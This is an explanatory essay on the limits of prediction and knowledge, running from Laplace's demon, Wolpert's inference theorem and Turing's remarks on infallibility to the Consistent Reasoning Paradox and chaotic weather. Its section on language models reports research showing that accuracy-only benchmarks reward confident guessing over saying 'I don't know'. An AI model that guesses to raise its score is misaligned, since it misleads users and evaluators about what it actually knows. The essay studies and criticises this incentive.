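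Laplace's demon would also need somewhere to store the state of the world. Suppose a world contains 100 particles, each with two possible states, and ten of them make up the demon's memory. The world has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, but the memory has only 1,024, so it cannot hold a different record for each state of the world. A rough record may be little use where small errors grow quickly, as they do in the weather. This counting argument might not apply to an infinite memory, but *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists a theorem that nothing inside the universe can model the universe completely.

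Even with unlimited memory, an insider could not collect the whole state. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that in a Newtonian world no list of past events determines what happens next, because something missing from the list might exert a force. The insider also has to know that the list is complete, and she cannot learn that by observing more events.

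In relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so one can measure the gap between what people on Earth can know and what they would need to know to predict the future. What happens on Earth a year from now can depend on anything within one light-year of Earth today. If a flash of light occurs half a light-year away today, nobody on Earth can see it until it arrives in six months. Old records do not fill the gap. Light that set out 1,000 years ago has had time to reach Earth from up to 1,000 light-years away, but next year's events depend on the world of that time out to 1,001 light-years. Ismael goes further and holds that the missing facts are not even fixed yet, because relativity has no universal present in which they already exist. The limit on knowledge does not depend on this claim, since nobody on Earth can see the flash yet even if it has already happened.

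### What quantum mechanics denies

Laplace assumed there is an exact state to know. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, no particle has both an exact position and an exact momentum. If the spread in an electron's position is 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom, the spread in its velocity is at least 580 kilometres per second. On the usual view, the most complete description of the electron is its wave function, which gives probabilities for measurement results.

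On most readings of quantum mechanics, some measurement results involve real chance. Suppose a physicist prepares silver atoms so that a vertical magnet always deflects them upwards, and then sends them through a horizontal magnet instead. Half go left and half go right, and nothing about an atom beforehand settles which way it will go. A demon that knew everything about the present could only give "left" a probability of 50%, so if it had to name a side, it would be wrong about half the time.

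In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, in which every particle always has an exact position and the wave function guides its motion. In the simplest arrangement, atoms that start in the left half of the beam go left and the others go right, so an outside demon could predict each one. If a physicist measures which half an atom is in, she changes the wave function, and the atom's path then depends on where it is within that half, so her best forecast is still 50%. Bohm's theory agrees with ordinary quantum mechanics if particles start out spread according to the usual probabilities, and on that assumption nobody inside the world can learn enough about their positions to do better.

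The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is also deterministic. The atom goes both ways, in separate branches of the world, and each branch contains a version of the physicist who sees one result. A demon could calculate all the branches, but it would have no single answer if she asked beforehand which result she would see.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Even in a deterministic world without quantum mechanics, some forecasts are bound to fail. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash next, and it flashes the other one. Such a box is easy to build and obeys deterministic laws. Write the forecast as *P* and the flash as *A*, each 0 for red and 1 for green. The wiring makes *A* = 1 − *P*, and the forecast is right only if *A* = *P*. Both equations hold only if *P* = ½, but *P* must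 be 0 or 1.

The predictor may understand the box perfectly and still announce the wrong color. Suppose it prints "red" whenever it can find no correct forecast. It can work out that it will print "red" and that the box will then flash green. It could record this true belief by sealing a note that says "green" in an envelope. A box that could read the predictor's memory would be a harder case, like the hostile demon with the coin, because it would make any belief about the next flash false.

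Many announced predictions affect the outcome they predict and still come true. Suppose a candidate's supporters tend to stay at home when the polls look good, so that her share of the vote is 70% minus 0.4 times the share a pollster announces. If he announces 60%, she gets only 46%, but if he announces 50%, she gets 50%, as he predicted.

Karl Popper opened the debate about such cases in 1950, with two papers on indeterminism in quantum and classical physics. According to Takács, he derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered secret forecasts rather than announced ones. He imagined a chooser who wants above all to falsify any prediction of what she will do, knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies. If the information implied that she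 would take the bus, she would see this and take the train, so it must imply a false forecast or none. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict her choice from that information, even in secret. He thought she could defeat forecasts of probabilities too. If the predictor expects her to take the bus *r*% of the time, she can take it (100 − *r*)% of the time. That rule would fulfil a forecast of 50%, but she could choose another rule.

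Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to follow the chooser's reasoning to predict her, and she has to follow his to defy him. Suppose that following someone's reasoning takes at least one step more than the reasoning itself. If she takes 1,000 steps, he needs at least 1,001, but if he takes 1,001, she needs at least 1,002, so they cannot both finish. If he finishes, he predicts her correctly, and if he cannot, he has to guess. For any predictor, then, some possible chooser can escape, but no chooser can escape every possible predictor.

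A predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the person whose actions it predicts. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives an example from the theory of computation, in which a program that runs for *n*<sup>2.0001</sup> steps can simulate any program that runs for *n*<sup>2</sup> steps.

This works for secret forecasts but not for announced ones. If the predictor has to reveal its forecast to the box, no amount of speed will help, because the box acts last. Philosophers who revived the puzzle in 2010 explained it by distinguishing predictions made inside the world from those made outside it. In a deterministic world, the initial state fixes both the insider's forecast and the flash that follows. Requiring them to match adds a further condition, which the world may not meet. An outside observer's forecast is not an event in the world, so nothing stops it from matching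 the flash. She can foresee that the insider will print "red", that the box will flash green, and that the insider will be wrong. Most inside forecasts avoid the problem because they hardly affect what they predict, as when an astronomer predicts Jupiter's position.

The same distinction is also a reply to Takács's claim that the paradox shows scientific determinism contradicts itself. The box, the failed forecast and the flash all follow from the initial state, and an outside observer could predict all three.

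It remains odd to imagine a predictor that is always right meeting a box that never malfunctions. Ismael compares this with a time traveller who sets out to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. Something has to go wrong, but it would be strange if the initial state of an ordinary world had to include the accident. Ismael's explanation is that the perfect predictor was never possible, because nothing inside the universe can know its total state and because the forecast is itself one of the causes of the flash. The second reason matters more for the box, since anyone can learn its wiring without knowing the state of the universe.

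### Two predictors in one world

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proves a limit that does not depend on anyone acting contrary to a prediction. The limit applies to inference devices. An inference device is anything that someone can set up to consider a question and that then answers yes or no, such as a computer that makes forecasts, a scientist reading an instrument, or a person remembering the past. A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every possible history of the world in which the device has that setup.

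Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Wolpert's theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can each infer the other's answers. To see why, suppose Alice and Bob are such devices. Someone asks Bob, "Will Alice answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob answer no?"

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Alice |
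| Yes | No | Bob |
| No | Yes | Bob |
| No | No | Alice |

Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them is wrong each time. If Bob is right 90% of the time they are asked these questions, Alice is right 10% of the time.

A single device also cannot correctly answer the question "Is the answer you are about to give no?" Wolpert shows that such a question can look like one about the outside world. In a deterministic universe, all the states in which the demon is thinking "yes" at 11 o'clock lead to a particular set of states at noon. At 10 o'clock, the demon is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside that set, and its answer is whatever it is thinking at 11. If it is thinking "yes", the universe will be in the set, and if it is thinking "no", the universe will be outside it, so the demon is wrong either way.

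More computing power does not help the demon. Telling it the correct answer does not help either, because the correct answer depends on the answer it gives. A team of demons with an overseer is just a larger device, and there is still a question it cannot answer. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) concludes that in any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

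The theorem covers only devices that must answer yes or no, so it does not prove that a world cannot contain two infallible reasoners. If Alice can say "I don't know", Bob can truthfully answer that she will not say yes, and neither of them makes a mistake. The devices must also be independent. If Bob's setup restricted Alice's so that nobody could ask both questions together, the contradiction need not arise. Wolpert also proves that for any quantity there is some possible device that infers it. He says that Laplace was wrong only in a limited sense, and an intellect outside the universe would not be an inference device of this kind.

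### The set of all truths

The demon's knowledge concerns physical events, whereas an omniscient being would know truths of every kind. In *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, Plantinga and Grim (1993) debate whether these truths form a totality that anyone could know. Grim argues that they do not, using Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members.

A set of three truths, *a*, *b* and *c*, has eight subsets, including the empty set and the whole set. Cantor's proof for infinite sets starts from an attempt to pair the members with all the subsets, and the same method works on this small set. Suppose *a* is paired with {*a*, *b*}, *b* with {*c*}, and *c* with the empty set. The members that do not belong to the subsets they are paired with are *b* and *c*, and no member is paired with {*b*, *c*}. Any pairing in any set misses the subset built this way, because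 if some member *d* were paired with it, *d* would belong to it exactly if *d* did not.

Suppose that there is a set *T* of all truths, and pick one of them, say that snow is white. For each subset of *T*, it is true either that "snow is white" belongs to that subset or that it does not. Each subset supplies a different truth, so there are at least as many truths as subsets of *T*. But *T* has more subsets than members, so it must leave out some truths. Grim concludes that no being is omniscient, because the things an omniscient being knew would form a set of all truths.

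Plantinga agrees that there is probably no set of all truths but denies that an omniscient being needs one. He thinks that "every proposition is either true or not true" and "God knows every true proposition" both make sense without a set of all propositions. Grim replies that the standard theory of the word "every" uses sets, and he rebuilds his argument with properties instead. If some property applies to all and only truths, then any way of assigning properties to those truths leaves out at least one property, that of being a truth to which its assigned property does not apply. This again leads to more truths than the original property covered.

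Plantinga rejects the assumption that such a left-out property always exists. In some cases it would be the property of not applying to oneself, which would apply to itself if and only if it did not. He adds that the argument is not specific to omniscience, since it would also prevent anyone from saying that everything is identical to itself. Grim accepts that it would also rule out logical laws about all propositions.

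Anyone who states Grim's conclusion seems to be talking about all truths, which the conclusion rules out. Grim thinks careful use of quotation marks can avoid this problem, but Lembke (2012) calls the argument self-referentially incoherent. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that being a truth is not the kind of property that sorts things into countable items, so the lack of a set of all truths does not count against omniscience.

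Even if Grim is right, he has not found a question that a reasoner must get wrong. His method produces a truth outside any given set of truths, but a reasoner could then learn that truth. Complete information about a particular question is also far less than knowledge of everything, since Jill, for example, needed only one more fact to cure John.

### Two gods

A being might know every fact about its world and still not know which individual in that world it is. The philosopher John Perry described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but he still does not know that he is Lingens or that he is standing in aisle five. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extends the point to complete knowledge. He imagines two gods who know every true proposition about the world they share.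 Neither knows whether he is the god who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna or the one who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

Lewis takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, so learning a proposition means ruling out the other worlds. The gods have ruled out every world but one, so they have no propositions left to learn. But both of them live in that world, and in Lewis's account each fails to ascribe to himself a property that he has. One god, for example, lives on the tallest mountain but doesn't know that he does. This kind of ignorance can affect decisions. If the gods know that the tallest mountain is about to erupt, neither knows whether to leave home.

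Some philosophers reply that Lewis's gods are ignorant in an ordinary way. Someone can know that the evening star is a planet without knowing that the morning star is one, although both are Venus. Likewise, a god can know that the god on the tallest mountain throws manna without knowing "I throw manna", because he has not learned that he is that god. On this view, two propositions can differ even if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, so "The evening star is the morning star" and "I am the god on the tallest mountain" are both propositions someone can learn. If so, Lewis was wrong to say that the gods know every true proposition. Both sides can agree that the gods lack something that a complete description of the world from outside would not supply.

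A physicist in a many-worlds universe would be in a similar position after her magnet had sorted an atom but before she looked at the result. She could know that there were two branches and everything each contained without knowing which one she was in, although, unlike the gods, she could find out by looking.

Grim also argues against omniscience from first-person knowledge. If only Lingens can know what he knows when he thinks "I am Lingens", then nobody else knows everything. Torre answers in *De Se Knowledge and the Possibility of an Omniscient Being* that Lewis's theory allows two senses in which someone else can know what Lingens knows, and that one of them is compatible with an omniscient being. Nobody else would gain knowledge by thinking "I am Lingens", because their thought would be false.

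### What each argument rules out

| Source of the limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Quantum chance, if it is real | Certain prediction of some events, even from outside the world |
| Facts beyond an insider's reach | Complete information about the present for anyone inside the world |
| The contrary box | A correct forecast that the box receives before it acts |
| Wolpert's theorem | Guaranteed self-prediction, and guaranteed mutual prediction by independent devices |
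| Grim's argument, if its premises hold | A totality of all truths |
| The two gods | The assumption that a full description of the world includes one's own place in it |

A reasoner that can withhold judgement can avoid false beliefs despite these limits. But the predictor may then have to withhold judgement on a question as simple as which light the box will flash, even though a bystander who has seen the forecast can answer it at once.

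## Turing's theorem-proving machine and the choice between error and silence

Unlike the contrary box, which defeats a predictor by reacting to its forecast, a formula of logic does not react to anything. The axioms and rules of a logical system determine which formulas have proofs, so a machine that has them has complete information. Yet for many systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable or unprovable. The British mathematician Alan Turing discussed this limit in a talk to the London Mathematical Society, *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, and concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

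A proof is a finite series of steps, so a machine can go through all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. If a formula has a proof, the machine will find it. If the formula has none, the machine will search for ever, because failing to find a short proof does not rule out a longer one. Its designer could make it stop after a billion attempts and print "unprovable". It would then answer every question, but it would be wrong about any provable formula whose proof came later in the search. A faster machine could search further and make fewer mistakes, but it would still make some. Cleverer tests can identify some unprovable formulas, but never all of them.

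Turing presented this as an argument that opponents might use against intelligent machines. A mathematician who could not decide about a formula would look for new methods of proof and so ought to reach a decision eventually, but the machine would give no answer. Turing replied that the machine deserved "fair play". A designer could let it give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. People tend to overlook those mistakes and give the mathematician another chance, but they probably would not do the same for the machine. He added that the theorems do not establish how intelligent a machine could be when it is not claimed to be infallible.

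Taken literally, his remark is too strong. A machine that prints "provable" only when it has found a proof cannot be wrong, and it might still prove theorems that no human has proved. But it can never go beyond the methods its designer gave it. Copeland (2008) reports in *The Mathematical Objection* that Turing said in about 1951 that the danger of mistakes was an "unavoidable corollary" of a mathematician's power to find entirely new methods.

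A mathematician cannot avoid this danger by using her old methods to check a new one that settles questions they leave open. If the old methods could prove that all the new method's results were true, they could already prove those results themselves. She therefore has to rely on something she cannot fully check if she wants to settle more questions.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered the common claim that machines never make mistakes. He distinguished errors of functioning, caused by mechanical or electrical faults, from errors of conclusion, in which a machine prints something false. An idealised machine cannot make errors of functioning, but it can easily make errors of conclusion. It might print "0 = 1" all day, or use a sensible method to generalise from its observations and reach a false result. The theorem-prover that gives up after a billion attempts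 makes errors of conclusion while working as designed.

### A program that defeats its checker

A short program shows why some questions force a choice between error and silence. Call a program well-behaved if it always stops eventually. Suppose that a checker reads the text of any program and answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know", and that it always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now write a program called G with these instructions:

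1. Run the checker on the text of G.
2. If the answer is "well-behaved", repeat a pointless step for ever.
3. If the answer is anything else, stop.

Programmers have standard ways to let a program use its own text, so G is a perfectly ordinary program.

| Checker's answer | What G does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Well-behaved" | Runs for ever | The checker is wrong |
| "Not well-behaved" | Stops | The checker is wrong |
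| "Don't know" | Stops | The checker makes no mistake but misses a well-behaved program |

A checker that never errs must therefore answer "don't know" about G. The checker has G's complete text, so missing information is not the cause. More time or memory would not help, because G always runs the whole checker before doing anything else. The designer could add a rule that labels G well-behaved, but that would produce a new checker, which could not correctly classify a new version of G.

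The same argument supports Turing's claim about formulas. In a suitable logical system, one can write, for each program, a formula that is provable exactly when the program stops. A machine that correctly sorted every formula as provable or unprovable could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and G rules out such a machine.

The problem also arises for questions that can be settled in a finite time. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a trillion steps by running it for that long. But suppose a checker always answers this question in far fewer steps, and a program runs the checker on itself, stops if the answer is "no", and runs for ever otherwise. If the checker answers "no", the program stops within the limit. If it answers "yes", the program never stops. Both answers are wrong, so the checker can avoid error only by answering "don't know", in which case the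 program runs for ever and the correct answer was "no".

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Both programs come from Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, who use them to prove that no AI system can have all of these properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never makes a false claim, although it may abstain.
- It is trusted, meaning that some group of people assume it is accurate.
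- It is human-level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

An accurate system cannot call G well-behaved. People who trust the system to be accurate can conclude from this that G will stop. They then have a short proof of something the system can never report, so the system is not human-level.

This simple version of G would run for ever if the checker did. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore construct another program for checkers that may never finish or that make random choices. Its input is the text of a program and a supposed record of the checker certifying that program as well-behaved. It stops if the record is not genuine, and otherwise runs the certified program on the same input and adds the word "Not" to the output. When the checker is accurate, the new program always finishes, because the checker certifies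 only programs that stop. But if there were a genuine record of the checker certifying the new program itself, then the new program, given that record and its own text, would have to produce an output that differed from its own output. An accurate checker therefore has no chance of certifying it, even by luck.

Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what programs do. For example, they apply to whether a program will ever enter a state its designers consider harmful, provided that running the checker does not itself cause the harm.

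Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that are calibrated rather than always right. Their system gives randomized answers when asked whether a program will halt (stop). The share of runs in which it answers "halts" must be within 25 percentage points of the program's actual chance of halting, unless it never gives that answer. They write a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times and checks whether it answers "halts" more than half the time. If it does, the program almost always runs for ever, and if it answers "halts" less than half the time, the program almost always stops.

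| Share of runs in which the system answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting |
|---|---|
| 80% | At most 1% |
| 50% | At most 10%, because the test will probably never finish |
| 30% | At least 99% |
| 0% | At least 99% |

A system satisfies the requirement only if it never answers "halts", even though the program is then almost certain to halt. Panigrahy and Sharan state that the system must abstain every time, but their 25-point margin would allow it to answer "does not halt" in up to about a quarter of runs.

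This kind of calibration is much stricter than a weather forecaster's because it applies to each program separately. A system could be badly wrong about one contrary program and still be as well calibrated as a good forecaster on the programs people usually write.

The definition of "human-level" is similarly demanding. A system that surpassed every human at everything else would fail to meet it because of one program built from the system's own text. People have similar blind spots. Anna cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Anna never asserts this sentence", but anyone else can if she never does. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that an accurate system might solve a vast number of other problems. They suggest that programs that call on the system predicting their behavior may not be far-fetched once systems have general-purpose abilities. Such programs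 cause this problem only if they also do the opposite of what the system predicts.

The humans' advantage also comes from assuming that the system is accurate, not from better reasoning. Without that assumption, they can prove only that *if* the system is accurate, G is well-behaved, and the system can prove that too. But if the system assumed its own accuracy, it would conclude that G was well-behaved, give that answer and be wrong. An accurate system therefore cannot assume that it is accurate, just as the ideal thinker who never makes a mistake in logic cannot be certain of that.

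Trust can also lead people to a false conclusion. If the system mistakenly classifies G as well-behaved, G runs for ever, but the people who trust the system still have their supposed proof that it stops. If they trust the system because it has passed a million tests, they can be very confident that G stops, but they have not proved it. If the system could instead answer "well-behaved if I am accurate", that answer would express everything they had proved, and G would stop.

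### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose used a similar argument to conclude that the human mind is not a machine. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that includes enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas and Penrose argued that for any machine that proves theorems, a mathematician can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove, so she is not that machine. But she can see this only if she knows that the machine is consistent, and she may be no more able to know that than people who trust an AI system.

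Turing discussed this argument in 1950, before Lucas or Penrose published theirs. He pointed out that nobody had proved that human minds were free of such limits. He thought people really do feel superior when they catch a machine in this way, but he gave the feeling little importance because people often give wrong answers themselves. A person who outwits one machine also has not outwitted all machines, and another might be cleverer than she is.

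Copeland sees another weakness in the argument. As Penrose himself admitted, it works equally well against an imaginary machine with an oracle that reveals which programs stop, and against machines with still more powerful oracles. If it succeeds, the mind is not any of these machines either, a conclusion that Penrose called "rather alarming". Gödel thought his theorems could show that the mind is not a machine only if one also assumes that human beings could in principle answer every question about numbers. Without that assumption, he allowed that some machine might equal human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it did, or even that all its theorems were correct.

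In Copeland's reading of Turing, a mind is equivalent to a different machine at each stage of its development. A mathematician who learns a new method of proof becomes, in effect, a machine that can prove more, so she may later prove a statement that is beyond her today. Gödel saw a problem with a similar idea about a series of machines. If the series follows a mechanical plan, one machine could do the work of all of them, and that machine would also have a limit. Copeland suggests Turing might have appealed to chance, since Turing wanted learning machines to include a random element.

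Random choices would let the mathematician depart from a fixed plan but would not remove the risk of error. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem covers systems that make such choices, so a machine that learned partly by chance and never erred still could not certify a program built from its own text.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) find a similar choice between error and silence in basic arithmetic. In one example, a patient named Jen can have either or both of two chemotherapy treatments, and needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. If the treatments deliver the drug at rates of 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have only the faster one, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, she can divide the two seconds between the treatments in any way.

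Suppose the second rate is always 1/2 and the first varies from problem to problem. A question can give the first rate as a fraction, a decimal or a computer program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Bastounis and colleagues call a reasoner consistent if it correctly answers every question that describes the same problem, whatever form the numbers take.

According to Part I of their paradox, some AI can answer every question correctly if each problem has only one wording. It can calculate both rates more and more precisely until it can tell them apart, then choose the faster treatment. This method would never finish if the rates were equal, but only one problem has equal rates, so the designer can store the answer to that one.

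According to Part II, an AI that answers every wording will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. A simplified version of the argument uses a question that contains the AI's own code. The question describes the first treatment's rate by a program that prints 0.5, 0.50, 0.500 and so on while it runs the AI on this same question. If the AI gives Jen the first treatment at least half of the time, the program settles on a rate just below 1/2, so she should have had only the second. If the AI gives her mostly the second, the program settles on a rate just above 1/2, so she should have had only the first.

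Bastounis and colleagues show how to write such questions for any AI that always answers. In the programming language MATLAB, a trillion of these questions can each be at most 3,312 characters longer than the AI's code, and they need only the part of that code that handles basic arithmetic. The problems used in the argument are strictly easier than predicting whether programs stop, so the argument does not depend on that being impossible.

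Part III is about detecting these errors. Suppose the AI gives Jen only the first treatment, and a checker knows that giving her only the second would be correct. The AI is also right if the rates are equal and wrong if they differ, so the checker still has to find out whether they are equal. Checking is therefore harder than solving the problem. Letting the checker make random choices does not help, because no checker can have a better than 50% chance of being right on every question. Bastounis and colleagues infer that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, but this does not follow for the questions people usually ask. A checker could be right about 95% of those and still have no better than a 50% chance of being right on a question designed to make it fail.

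According to Part IV, an AI may give a correct answer that no AI can prove is correct. For example, the program for the first rate might keep printing 1/2 unless it finds a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics, and then settle on a slightly higher rate. If there is no contradiction, giving Jen only the second treatment is correct. But by another of Gödel's theorems, those axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so nobody can use them to prove that the answer is correct.

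Part V describes an AI that is never wrong and always explains its answers, but sometimes answers "I don't know". It gets a time limit with each question and calculates the rates more and more precisely. If it finds a difference between them before time runs out, it gives an answer and a proof. Otherwise it gives up. Whenever the rates differ, the AI will find the answer if the time limit is long enough, but if they are equal, it will answer "I don't know" however long it has.

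Saying "I don't know" therefore improves accuracy, but it leaves the user unsure whether to wait. An answer with a proof is final, whereas "I don't know" may mean that the AI needs another minute or that no amount of time would help. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, without the time limit, no AI can answer every question in which the rates differ, never err and always respond, all at once. A search for proofs has the same weakness, since a machine that has not yet found a proof cannot always determine whether one exists.

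Bastounis and colleagues take the paradox to show that human-like intelligence brings human-like fallibility. They argue that a human-level AI could not simply refuse long questions, because it must imitate people, and someone with a scroll bar can find the last digit of a string of any length. But a person given one of the questions built from an AI's code would probably give up, and Bastounis and colleagues agree that people cope by saying "I don't know". Error is unavoidable for the AI because it is required to always answer, which people don't do.

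Some of these errors would also be harmless. If the two rates differ only in the millionth decimal place, the wrong treatment will give Jen almost exactly the right dose in almost the shortest time.

### Why language models guess

Language models often give plausible but false answers to ordinary questions, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

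Some of these errors begin in the first stage of training, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by encountering it. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, about 20% of those that come up next will probably be new to the model. It has to guess these, and almost every guess will be wrong, because only one date in 365 is right. After this stage, a model whose probabilities match the text should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contained no errors.

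Other mistakes involve no missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models discourage it. They award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses and gets four right, so it scores 64 despite making 36 errors. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but perhaps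 less than for a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose between models partly by their scores, so these tests favour models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can then expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

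if it answers, and 0 if it abstains. Answering is better only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, but one that is 70% likely can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should abstain.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by the same researchers, tested this idea on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to about 14%, but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at the number of correct answers would have rejected the method. When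 the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. When the rule was to make a best guess, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

The models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but not often enough. Without the double check, all four had negative scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time.

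OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 research, concludes that no model will ever answer every question correctly, because some questions have no available answer. It also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable, because a model can abstain. This is compatible with the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, in which errors are unavoidable only for an AI that always answers. How often a model should abstain depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less damage than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be.

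## How far better data reduces error in weather forecasts

A language model that has never seen someone's birthday needs only one more fact to get it right, but a weather forecast starts from many measurements of wind, temperature and pressure, all of them slightly off. These errors grow as the forecast runs further ahead. More precise data would keep forecasts accurate for longer, and meteorologists have tried to work out how much longer.

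Suppose the error doubles every two days. Data a thousand times more precise would then buy about 20 extra days, because the smaller error has to double ten times (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024) to grow as large as the old one was at the start. In general, a forecast that starts with error *e* and becomes useless at error *E* lasts

2 × log<sub>2</sub>(*E*/*e*) days.

Each further 20 days of forecast requires another thousandfold improvement in the data, but a forecaster with good enough data could predict as far ahead as she liked. Scientists call a system chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially in this way.

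### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in a calculation for the research group AI Impacts, uses the simple example of a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless board. The disks stand in a triangle, each 2 cm in radius, with gaps of 5 cm between them. The ball leaves each disk at the same angle at which it arrived.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart that hit the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and they leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. They then travel at least the length of the gap, *L*, before reaching the next disk. By that time they are at least

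*L* × 2*d*/*R* = 5 × 2*d*/2 = 5*d*

apart, so the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If they start one atom's width apart (10<sup>−10</sup> metres), then after 12 bounces they are 5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres apart, or 2.4 cm. One ball could be heading for the centre of a disk while the other misses it completely.

Heninger concludes that no one, however intelligent, can predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width. This limit is too low for an object as heavy as a pinball. Quantum uncertainty alone would allow about 22 bounces for an 80-gram ball moving at one metre per second. Even so, making the starting error more than ten million times smaller adds only about ten bounces. Flaws in the ball, the disks and the launcher would spoil a real prediction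 much sooner.

People can still be very good at pinball. Heninger points out that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps, where its path is predictable. They can't predict how it will bounce between the disks, so they keep it away from the disks.

### The two-week limit

In pinball, more precise aim always lets a player predict more bounces. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that better data might not always extend a weather forecast in this way, because errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large ones. A forecast can be wrong about a single cloud within an hour. The error then spreads to the storm the cloud belongs to, and later to the weather of a whole region.

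Suppose perfect data on features 1,000 km across would allow a five-day forecast. Adding data on features 500 km across would extend it by two and a half days, adding features 250 km across would extend it by another day and a quarter, and so on. The total, 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, never exceeds ten days, however fine the data become. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that because of such a limit, some fluids that obey deterministic laws are "observationally indistinguishable" from fluids that don't. Many meteorologists use "butterfly effect" only for this finite limit, not for ordinary chaos.

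How far better data can extend forecasts depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small features. If energy falls off gently towards smaller sizes, errors grow faster at each smaller size, and the forecast range has a finite limit. If it falls off steeply enough, errors grow about equally fast at every size, and better data keep extending the range. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he emphasised results for the gentle pattern even for large weather systems, where theory and observation favour the steep one. The gentle pattern appears in the real atmosphere only at sizes below about 400 km.

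The familiar two-week limit is older than Lorenz's paper. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Much better models have since produced similar results.

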